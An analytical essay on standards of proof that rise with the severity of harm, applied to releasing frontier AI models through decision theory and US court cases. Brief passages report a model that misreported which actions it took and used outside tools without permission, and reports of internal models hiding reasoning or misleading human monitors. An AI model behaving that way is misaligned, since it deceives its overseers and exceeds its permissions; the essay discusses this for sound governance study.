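# Standards of proof that rise with the severity of harm, and their use in declaring frontier AI systems safe enough

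## What it means to ask for stronger proof when the possible harm is worse

Under a graded standard of proof, a decision-maker needs stronger evidence when a mistake could cause greater harm. Courts, for example, require stronger proof to send a person to prison than to settle a debt. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed rules of this kind for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules govern whether a developer may train a model further, use it inside the company, or release it.

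Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model and still has three worries. The model might help someone write more convincing messages for a small fraud. It might help someone plan an attack that kills thousands. Or, while working as an agent with software tools, it might act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot reverse, which is known as loss of control. Two weeks of testing found nothing alarming on any of the three. Should that be enough evidence in each case to release the model?

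Two quiet weeks should probably be enough evidence for the fraud risk. If the developer turns out to be wrong, some people lose money, but the developer can correct the model and the police can investigate, since identity fraud is already illegal, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. These remedies do little good after a mass-casualty attack, and after a loss of control there may be nobody able to correct anything. Two quiet weeks therefore seem too little evidence for those two harms.

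OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in September 2026, when it dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it would push ahead on a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as normal business, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. Both accounts can be true, because how serious it is for an agent to overstep its instructions depends on whether the worst outcome is a spoiled spreadsheet or loss of control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence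 of aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows what people intend, throughout training.

### The graded rule and its two rivals

The rule is that the worse the harm a system could do, the stronger the evidence of safety must be before anyone proceeds. The evidentiary bar is the standard of proof a developer must meet, and the kinds of evidence it must provide, before training, using or releasing a system. A graded bar rises with the severity class, which is a category based on the size of the harm, such as serious, catastrophic or extinction-level. How steeply the bar should rise depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

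An early version of this standard appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). A model whose use is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks would face no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer would have to install state-of-the-art guardrails against the dangerous ones. If a model poses severe risks that the developer cannot mitigate "with sufficiently high confidence", the developer should not deploy it. The quoted phrase is the whole standard of proof, and it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

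One view, stricter than the graded rule, holds that an unquantifiable risk is intolerable in itself. On this view, if nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a system will kill everyone, nobody can show that the chance is small enough, so nobody may build the system. The closest proposal in current American politics is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote, in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His stated reason is control rather than the lack of a reliable estimate, but the effect is much the same, since a permanent ban leaves developers no test to pass. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, comes close to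 the same position. It would require technical teams to demonstrate acceptably low risk, but it acknowledges that watertight demonstrations may be impossible before very advanced models are trained, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Unlike a permanent ban, a pause can end once the evidence is available.

The opposing view is that work may proceed until someone shows harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues, who opposed a California AI bill because, they said, there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Their description of the record has held up so far. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

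*Pitfalls* replies that requiring evidence before making rules can make the evidence harder to get, because the postponed rules include the transparency rules that would produce it. Also, when a harm is irreversible, proof that comes only with the harm itself comes too late. *Taking control* (2023) similarly criticizes the companies' own scaling policies, which let development continue unless tests find dangerous capabilities. It argues that these policies allow dangerous scaling until the risks have already come true. That is a little unfair, since a capability test can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but development does continue if the test misses the danger.

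Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable for governments to act on. If they are right, one reader could conclude that nobody should build a system whose risk can't be measured, and another that governments should not restrict an industry on guesswork. The premise supports neither conclusion until someone adds a default, which is a decision about what happens when the evidence can't settle the question.

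*AI as Normal Technology* makes a serious argument for the permissive default. It holds that drastic interventions, designed on the assumption that superintelligent AI will be hard to control, would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. It instead recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. This objection also applies to the graded rule, because each increase in the standard of proof delays benefits as well as harms. But the graded rule can confine the delay to systems that could do the worst damage. Some people who reject both extremes favor a different compromise. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that laissez-faire is unlikely to work, but that a licensing body would concentrate too much power over too broad a technology.

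### The standard and the burden

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before treating a claim as established. American courts mostly use three:

- **More likely than not**, also known as the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities. Anything above 50 percent will do. Most civil suits turn on this standard.
- **Clear and convincing evidence.** The claim must be highly probable, and the judge or jury must firmly believe it. New York courts apply this standard when they decide whether to hospitalise a mentally ill person against their will.
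- **Beyond reasonable doubt.** No doubt may remain that rests on reason and common sense, though absolute certainty is unnecessary. A criminal conviction requires this. Courts attach no official number to it; informal estimates tend to sit around 90 percent.

The burden of proof, unlike the standard of proof, is the duty to establish the claim, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short.

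The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the standard of proof and who has to meet it. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has read all the available evidence about a model and is 70 percent sure that it cannot help with a mass-casualty attack. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it can release the model under a "more likely than not" standard but not under "clear and convincing evidence". If a regulator instead has to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it under any of the three standards, because the evaluator puts the probability of danger at only 30 percent.

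A standard of proof that rises with the severity of the possible harm protects the public only if the developer has to prove that a model is safe. If the state has to prove that it is dangerous, the models that could do the most damage become the hardest to stop.

Most proposals for a strict bar therefore put the burden of proof on developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have them present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly has governments decide how severe each kind of impact is and how much risk to accept, while developers demonstrate that they have stayed within that limit. The draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress differs on the narrow question of blocking a model. Developers would have to test and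 report, but according to Baker Botts, only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to halt it.

### The chance of harm and confidence in the estimate

A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 10 percent. How likely it is to rain and how far to trust her estimate are separate questions. Tomorrow's weather won't settle the second, because a dry day is likely whether the true chance is 10 percent or 1 percent. We can check her estimate by counting how many of the days for which she forecast 10 percent were wet. If about one in ten were, her figure deserves trust. If four in ten were, rain is probably more likely than she says. Somebody who took up forecasting this morning may also say 10 percent, but has no past forecasts to check.

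Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this point about superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17 percent chance, the figure is useful because they have given 17 percent to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17 percent of those happened.

Rules for AI need both a risk limit and a measure of confidence. The risk limit is the highest chance of a given harm that the decision-maker will tolerate, and corresponds to the forecaster's 10 percent. Confidence is the probability that the safety claim is true, and corresponds to the trust the forecaster has earned. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, keep the two separate. Their illustrative risk limit rules out any system whose chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. They also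 ask the developer to explain how confident it is that each of its claims is true.

Some more invented numbers show why a strict limit is not enough. Say a developer is 99 percent sure that its model's yearly chance of such an event is no more than one in ten million. If the developer has made a mistake somewhere, the chance is really one in a thousand. Weighing the two possibilities gives

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

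or about one in a hundred thousand, a hundred times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. The developer could tighten its claim from one in ten million to one in ten billion and the total would hardly move.

An AI developer's claim that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten million can't be checked against a track record, as a forecaster's predictions can, because no company has made hundreds of such claims that an outsider could compare with events. Confidence in the claim has to come from the quality of the argument and evidence for it. A safety case sets out both, in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

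Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence, and they ask the reader to presume the system unsafe until the argument succeeds. The objective might be the risk limit just described. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In their sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the case lapses once improvements in prompting and supporting software exceed a year's expected progress. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside specialists who tried to get the model to behave dangerously.

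There is disagreement about how much confidence a safety case deserves. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners in industries that use them believe they do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety engineers develop a safety case from the start of design through to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made once the model exists, that testing found no problem. They observe that aerospace systems are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because aircraft avoid crashing in tests. If they are right, a safety case for an AI model may justify much less confidence than a similar-looking one for an aircraft.

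### What a graded rule has to settle

Anyone who drafts such a rule has five questions to answer, and vague wording on any of them can undo the others.

Existing proposals set very different thresholds for severe harm. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, if the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Buhl and colleagues use 1,000 deaths in their sample risk limit, but tens of thousands when they define catastrophic risk. A biological attack that killed 500 people would meet the bill's threshold but neither of theirs.

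Proposals tend to be vague about how sure the decision-maker must be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would block models that pass such thresholds without matching gains in safety, but his essay gives no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In June 2026, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the US government had in effect begun to license frontier models while nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to show. He expected the government to refuse every request for general release until someone wrote a standard. Releases did resume, including GPT-6 Astra that September, but his complaint still holds because a developer cannot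 gather evidence to meet a standard that nobody has described.

The burden of proof has to be assigned before testing starts, because a party that learns the results first will want the burden to fall on the other side.

Requiring more safeguards is different from requiring stronger proof that they work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models of "High" capability, and also during development for those of "Critical" capability. A company could install twice as many filters and know no more about whether any of them works. The kind of evidence needed also changes as models improve. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer can no longer argue that it is unable to, and has to show that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use the capability. Some of that evidence may be getting less reliable. Business Standard's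 *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that unnamed sources told the news site Axios that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or of producing explanations that mislead human monitors. If so, a clean-looking record of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Amodei has called for independent audits of companies' risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but asks who would do the audits and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He does not know how to specify a report that a company could not easily game.

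## Why a worse harm calls for more certainty

A developer deciding whether to release a model can mistakenly release a dangerous one or hold back a safe one. A stricter test catches more dangerous models but usually stops more safe ones too. How strict the test should be therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be compared with the other.

### Working out the bar

Call the gain from releasing a safe model B and the loss from releasing a dangerous one L. Both count everyone the release affects, not only the developer. Holding the model back counts as zero, so B and L measure the difference that releasing makes. If the model is safe with probability p, releasing it is worth, on average,

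pB − (1 − p)L

The developer should release only if this comes to more than zero, which means that pB must exceed (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and so

p > L / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the bar.

| Loss compared with gain | Probability of safety needed | Doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L = B | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| L = 9B | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| L = 999B | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

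The odds that the model is safe must be better than L to B. When L is much larger than B, making the loss ten times worse cuts the allowable probability that the model is unsafe by a factor of about ten. If L grows without limit while B stays fixed, as some people think happens with extinction, the required probability that the model is safe approaches 100 percent.

The evaluator in the earlier example was 70 percent sure that a model could not help with a mass-casualty attack. Odds of 70 to 30 justify release only if the loss would be less than about 2.3 times the gain, and it is hard to believe that the loss from a mass-casualty attack would be that small. "Safe" here means that the harm would not happen, so p has to account for both the chance of harm stated in a safety claim and the doubt about whether the claim is true.

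### Why severity alone does not set the bar

If L and B both double, the bar stays where it was. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) uses this point against lawyers' usual defence of the criminal standard, which is that criminal trials need strong proof because the stakes are high. High stakes make it worse to free a guilty person as well as to convict an innocent one, so they don't justify a higher bar on their own.

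The same point counts against justifying a graded bar for AI by the size of the harm alone. A model that could help design a pathogen might also speed up work on vaccines. Worse harms call for more certainty only if the danger, L, grows faster than the benefit, B.

It probably does, because B is usually much smaller than the model's total benefit. B is what the developer gains by releasing now instead of taking the best alternative, which is often to release a little later.

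Suppose a safe model would bring 100 units of benefit over ten years, and a dangerous one would do 900 units of harm. If the only choice is between releasing it now and never, the required probability that the model is safe is 900/1,000, or 90 percent. Now suppose the developer could spend a year on a test that would catch any dangerous model, and that waiting would lose 10 units of benefit. Releasing now instead of waiting gains only those 10 units if the model is safe, and still does 900 units of harm if it isn't. The required probability rises to 900/910, or about 99 percent.

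A year's delay with little downside raises the bar only if it produces evidence or better safeguards. If the test would miss half of all dangerous models, waiting would avoid only half the expected loss, and the bar would be 450/460, a little under 98 percent. If the test would miss all of them, the developer would have no reason to wait, since it would release a dangerous model anyway.

The objection to drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* can be included in the formula as a larger B. The more we lose by delaying a system, the less certain we need to be that it is safe. Doctors already reason this way. Kaplow observes that it makes sense to give a risky cancer treatment only to patients who almost certainly need it, but a cheap vitamin with almost no side effects may be worth giving to people who have only a small chance of benefiting.

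### Rudner's scientists and Kaplan's jurors

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Because no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, he argued, scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. Rudner concluded that values are part of the scientific method itself. Many philosophers and scientists at the time denied this, though they accepted that values affect which problems scientists choose to study.

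He compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. We'd want to be much surer about the drug. Conventional levels of statistical significance hide the same decision about how sure to be. A scientist who tests at the 5 percent level accepts a certain risk of error, and nothing in statistical theory makes 5 percent the right risk rather than 1 percent.

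Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists needed it to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they settled for that probability rather than a higher one, and whether they had consciously considered the question in this form.

His drug example includes the people a toxic batch would kill, but leaves out the patients who would go without the drug if the manufacturer threw away a good batch. If those patients would die, much less certainty that a batch is safe might be enough.

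John Kaplan, a legal scholar, included both mistakes when he applied decision theory to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out his rule. Di is the harm done by convicting an innocent person, and Dg the harm done by acquitting a guilty one. A jury should convict if the probability of guilt is greater than

1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

Multiplying top and bottom by Di gives Di/(Di + Dg), which is L/(L + B) with different symbols. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs to be about 91 percent sure to convict. If the two are equally bad, as courts usually assume in civil cases, the threshold is 50 percent. Justice Harlan made the same comparison between mistakes in his 1970 opinion in *Winship*.

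Kaplan also asked why judges don't simply give jurors a figure such as 99.5 percent. One of his answers was that in any rational system the right figure would vary with the crime, and even with the defendant. That would be a graded standard, but Kaplow's objection applies to it, because a more serious crime also makes a wrongful acquittal worse.

Mario Günther's *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026) avoids the objection by holding the harm of a wrongful acquittal fixed while the harm of a wrongful conviction rises with the undeserved punishment. If a wrongful conviction is s times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is s/(s + 1). Günther illustrates this by counting every three years in prison as one unit of severity, so a 30-year sentence for murder makes s equal to 10 and the threshold about 91 percent. On the same scale, the threshold for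 a 12-year sentence would be only 80 percent.

Günther gets this result by assuming that a judge aims only to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. He deliberately leaves out deterrence and the protection of the public from people who might offend again. A rule for AI can't leave these out, because its purpose is to protect the public. Its supporters have to show that L grows faster than B.

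### Should scientists accept hypotheses at all?

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He suggested that their job is to say how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it.

Suppose tests on a sample make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the claim that the batch has no active virus will give either the vet or the doctor the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the vet and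 the doctor can each decide whether it is high enough for their patients.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 98 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses of that kind either. He considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he admitted others. One was that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, without any indication of how well confirmed they are. He thought the difficulties might be fatal to his account, but that they couldn't make Rudner's correct.

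Jeffrey's argument does little to weaken the graded bar, because the bar applies to actions. If anything, the argument improves the rule. "The model is safe", like "the vaccine is clean", doesn't specify a use. The same test results could justify letting 20 employees use a model on a closed network without justifying its release to the public. A developer therefore needs a separate bar for each decision rather than a single verdict on the model.

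His division of labor is harder to maintain in practice. Philosophers now discuss the problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues that these advisers can't avoid value judgments, for deep-seated practical reasons. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives up the ideal altogether. Robert Audi examines an opposing reply from Isaac Levi, who distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. For example, someone could accept that a batch of vaccine is clean and still decline to inject a child with it.

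AI testing shows why it is hard to keep value judgments out of probability estimates. An evaluator might ask a model how to make a pathogen more infectious and get an answer that is half right. The evaluator has to score it as harmless or dangerous before anyone can calculate a probability. How to score doubtful cases depends on which mistake would be worse, so the probability that the decision-maker receives already includes a value judgment. Rudner advised being precise about such judgments, which an evaluator could do by publishing the scoring rule before running the test.

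There may also be no probability to report. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought a figure often could not be justified, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasts of AI catastrophe. One of those statisticians, Abraham Wald, proposed a rule called minimax that needs no prior probability. The decision-maker works out each possible procedure's average loss if the model is dangerous and its average loss if the model is safe, then chooses the procedure whose larger average loss is smallest.

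Suppose the loss from releasing a dangerous model, L, is 99 and the loss from refusing a safe one, B, is 1. A lenient test passes 5 percent of dangerous models and fails 5 percent of safe ones, so its expected loss is 4.95 if the model is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe. A strict test passes 0.5 percent of dangerous models and fails 40 percent of safe ones, so its expected losses are 0.495 and 0.4. Refusing every model loses nothing if the model is dangerous and 1 if it is safe. Minimax picks the option whose larger expected loss is smallest, which is the strict test, and a ban comes second. So even a very cautious rule, used without any estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, doesn't have to lead to a ban, though it still requires knowing the tests' error rates.

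Jeffrey thought minimax was far too cautious as a general policy because it treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much damage as possible. But he granted that such caution is sometimes wise, and said that nobody had yet explained when.

### How a bar changes behaviour

Kaplow's larger objection is that a probability cut-off is often the wrong thing to look for. When a trial concerns a past act, the verdict can't undo it and matters mostly because other people anticipate it. If courts demand less proof, they deter more harmful acts but also discourage more harmless ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits. The best standard depends on how much harmful and harmless behaviour change in response, and hardly at all on the probability that a particular defendant is liable. Demanding more proof can even lead to more wrongful convictions, because weaker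 deterrence may mean more crime and more investigations, and so more innocent people in court.

Kaplow treats licences separately because an authority's decision whether to license a driver or a nuclear power plant determines what happens next. The authority should refuse applicants with a given strength of evidence if the harm this prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up. The harm prevented is the number of dangerous applicants, times the chance that a dangerous applicant would produce such evidence, times the net loss each would cause. The benefit given up is the same product for safe applicants, with the gain from each in place of the loss. The first two factors in the two products together determine the probability that an applicant with this evidence is safe, and the remaining factors are L and B, so the comparison reduces to the bar derived above. Kaplow gives the example that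 an examiner should be surer about someone who wants to drive hazardous cargo than about someone who wants an ordinary driver's licence.

His version also shows how much the conclusion depends on the share of applicants who are dangerous. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely to come from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If 70 out of 100 systems are safe, a system with this result is about 96 percent likely to be safe. If only 30 out of 100 are safe, the likelihood falls to 81 percent, which is below a 90 percent threshold. Regulators can estimate the share of dangerous drivers from long records, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models.

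Many licensing rules also change what people do before they apply for a license. Kaplow mentions drug companies, which decide what to research partly by what they expect regulators to approve. He also points out that private decisions, such as product launches, involve a burden of proof, so a company's own release rule can have the same effects. For these mixed cases, he would add up the gains and losses from both the decision itself and the change in earlier behavior, then compare the totals.

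A standard of proof for AI can have both good and bad effects on developers. A developer that expects to have to prove safety has a reason to design for it from the start, which Feakins and colleagues say AI developers mostly fail to do. But the developer might instead abandon a useful model because the proof would cost too much. The formula L/(L + B) works for a single finished model, but whoever writes a standing rule must also consider these effects.

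### Comparing gains with losses

The formula assumes that somebody can compare L with B. The loss L might be thousands of deaths, and the gain B might be faster medical research or better spreadsheets. Different people may receive the gain and bear the loss. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Laurence Tribe concluded that lawyers had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods are at trial, and that these methods conflicted with other important values. But he was writing about courts, and Kaplow notes that many licensing and zoning bodies already weigh social harm against private benefit.

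Jeffrey showed that a choice between two actions depends only on ratios of differences in value, so the comparison requires only a judgment of how many times worse one mistake is than the other, not a price for a human life. A rough answer is often enough. Suppose one official thinks that wrongly releasing a model would be 100 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, and another thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad. The first needs to be about 99 percent sure that the model is safe before releasing it, and the second about 99.9 percent sure. If the evidence makes them both 95 percent sure, they both refuse, and if it makes them both 99.95 percent sure, they both agree to release. If they are both 99.5 percent sure, the first would release the model and the second would refuse. More precise arithmetic won't settle this, because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

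## How US courts choose a standard of proof by weighing what is at stake

American courts have the same problem as the two officials who disagree about how bad a wrongful release would be. Courts compare the two mistakes in words rather than figures, then choose one of the three standards of proof for a whole class of cases. When the government wants to take away someone's liberty or family, the Constitution's guarantee of due process, or fair procedure, requires a minimum standard, which the Supreme Court sets.

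### Weighing interests and mistakes

US courts usually choose a standard of proof with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials did not have to hold a hearing before they stopped a worker's disability benefits. Judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the government's interest in keeping that procedure. They also consider how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk, so a safeguard that would catch few mistakes counts for little, even if each mistake is terrible.

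The reasoning about standards of proof comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), not from *Mathews*. A New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the theft was more likely than not. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof fell short of the criminal standard, and the judge agreed but applied the statute. The boy was sent to a training school for 18 months, and the state could keep extending his stay until he turned 18. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that a child accused of a crime is entitled to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

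Justice Harlan agreed and wrote separately to explain why standards differ. He reasoned that a judge cannot know for certain what happened in the past and can only form a belief. The standard of proof specifies how strong that belief must be. Like Kaplan, whose article he cited, Harlan set the standard by comparing the two possible mistakes, and he thought convicting an innocent person was far worse than freeing a guilty one.

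Justice Black dissented. The Constitution never mentions proof beyond reasonable doubt, and he didn't want judges' own ideas of fairness to fill the gap.

### Why Texas needed more than a preponderance

Frank O'Neal Addington had spent years in and out of Texas mental hospitals. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At a six-day trial, the state presented evidence that he had serious delusions, had often threatened his parents, and had been involved in several assaults in the hospital. Two psychiatrists testified that he had schizophrenia and was probably dangerous. Addington didn't contest the facts and conceded that he was ill, but he disputed the prediction that he was dangerous.

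The jury, instructed to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence," found against Addington. He argued on appeal that the state should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought that even a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions 8–0.

Under a preponderance standard, the two sides share the risk of error about equally. The justices thought this unfair to the patient, who would lose far more from a wrongful commitment than the state would from a wrongful release. Commitment takes away a person's liberty and can leave a lasting stigma. The state gains nothing by confining someone who isn't both ill and dangerous. The justices also worried that a jury might commit someone because of a few odd episodes, even though almost everyone behaves oddly at times.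 They hoped a higher standard would make jurors take the decision more seriously.

This comparison is incomplete because a man whom the state wrongly releases may hurt someone, and Addington's mother had reason to worry about that. The justices recognized that the state may protect the community from dangerous patients, but they said little about how they weighed his mother's safety against his liberty.

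### Why the criminal standard was too high

The justices then reasoned that doctors, relatives and friends keep seeing a committed patient, so they have repeated chances to notice a wrongful commitment. They also reasoned that a seriously ill person whom the state does not commit isn't fully free either. They therefore declined to say that releasing a sick person is much better than committing a healthy one. They also wanted to keep the criminal standard mostly for criminal cases, because they saw it as part of the criminal law's moral force.

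The justices' other reason was that they doubted Texas or any other state could meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt in commitment cases. A criminal jury usually has to decide whether someone did a particular thing. A commitment jury also has to decide what the facts mean and whether the patient is likely to be dangerous, and it relies on psychiatrists whose diagnoses rest partly on impressions. If a state couldn't meet the standard, juries would have to turn away people who badly needed care. The justices settled on clear and convincing evidence as the minimum and let states demand more.

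### Whether anyone can meet the bar

A standard of proof for AI, too, must be attainable with the evidence the field can produce. Suppose even a perfect result on the best available tests would leave an evaluator only 97 percent sure that a model can't help with a biological attack. A 99 percent standard would then block every model, safe or not, and developers would have no reason to run the tests. Safety claims about AI are often more like psychiatric predictions than findings of guilt. Anyone with the logs can check that a model refused 1,000 dangerous requests, but they can only predict whether it will refuse the next expert who tries a new trick.

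Still, people who say that a standard is impossible to meet should have to show it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that about a dozen jurisdictions already required proof beyond reasonable doubt for civil commitment, but said this didn't prove that other states needed the same standard or could adapt to it. That is fair, but the Court gave no figures on how many ill people those jurisdictions had declined to commit. A developer who calls a standard unattainable should likewise have to explain which tests it tried and how close the results came to meeting the standard.

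The Court in *Addington* chose a lower standard partly because of the difficulty of proof, but also because it believed that doctors and families could correct mistaken commitments and that refusing to commit a sick person was itself harmful. Without reasons like these, the difficulty of proving safety doesn't justify going ahead. If engineers can't show that a bridge will hold, the city shouldn't open it on weaker evidence. After a loss of control over an AI system, there may be nobody able to correct the mistake, so *Addington* gives little support for a lower standard when that is the risk. Before adopting a standard, a drafter should find out whether any available evidence could meet it. If none could, the rule is in effect a ban, and the drafter should defend it as one.

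### Fixing the standard before the case begins

New York took three children from John and Annie Santosky in 1973 and 1974, and later asked a court to end the couple's parental rights permanently. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence to do this, although it required clear and convincing evidence for traffic infractions. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the state needed at least clear and convincing evidence to end parental rights. The majority stressed that the loss was severe and irreversible, whereas officials can reverse a civil commitment or a deportation, at least to some degree.

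The majority also thought that the state's control of the evidence made mistakes more likely. The state's caseworkers were the main witnesses. Because the state had custody of the children, it could influence how much contact the parents had with them, which was one of the issues in the case. If the state lost, it could gather more evidence and try again, as it did after its first case against the Santoskys failed. An AI developer has similar advantages, since it usually runs many of the tests itself and can keep testing until the results look good.

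The majority also held that the standard has to be set in advance for the whole class of cases, because the parties and the judge need to know from the start who bears the risk of a mistake. For AI, this is a reason to assign a standard to each severity class before any developer submits a model. A board that chose the standard after seeing the results could set it just low enough to pass a model it wanted to approve.

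Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had paid too much attention to the standard of proof. He wanted the Court to judge New York's procedure as a whole, including the lawyers, formal rules of evidence and several hearings it gave parents. He pointed out that even the majority wouldn't accept a single 30-minute hearing just because the judge applied a higher standard. The majority replied that lawyers and hearings supply information, but only the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be.

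An AI rule has to set both how sure a board must be that a system is safe and how thorough the testing must be. A board can't become 99 percent sure from two weeks of thin testing, even if the rule requires it. And if the board doesn't know how sure it needs to be, it can't judge whether even excellent test reports are enough.

In raising the standard of proof, the *Santosky* majority observed that 35 states had already done so, with no apparent effect on the speed or cost of hearings. A higher standard for AI could add much more delay and expense. Parents and social workers would probably present much the same evidence under either standard, but an AI developer might need months of new tests.

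The majority didn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though the parents' loss was permanent. It thought some issues, such as a parent's lack of affection, were too hard to prove to that level. Congress had already chosen the higher standard for Native American parents. The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 requires it before a court ends their parental rights, because Congress considered the loss of a child at least as great a penalty as a criminal one.

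### The same loss under a lower standard

In 1975, a man named Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., a crime that carried at most a year in prison. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital. After more than a year there, he demanded either his release or a new hearing at which the government would have to meet the *Addington* standard. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his demand by five votes to four. It held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough to commit him, and that the government could keep him in the hospital until he recovered or was no longer dangerous.

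The majority thought a mistake was less likely here than in an ordinary commitment. Jones had raised the insanity defense himself, and he had admitted committing a crime because of his illness. The majority therefore saw little risk that the government was confining a harmless eccentric. Jones objected that research didn't show that past dangerous acts predict future ones. The majority replied that legislatures may act while the science is unsettled and that courts should defer to their reasonable judgments.

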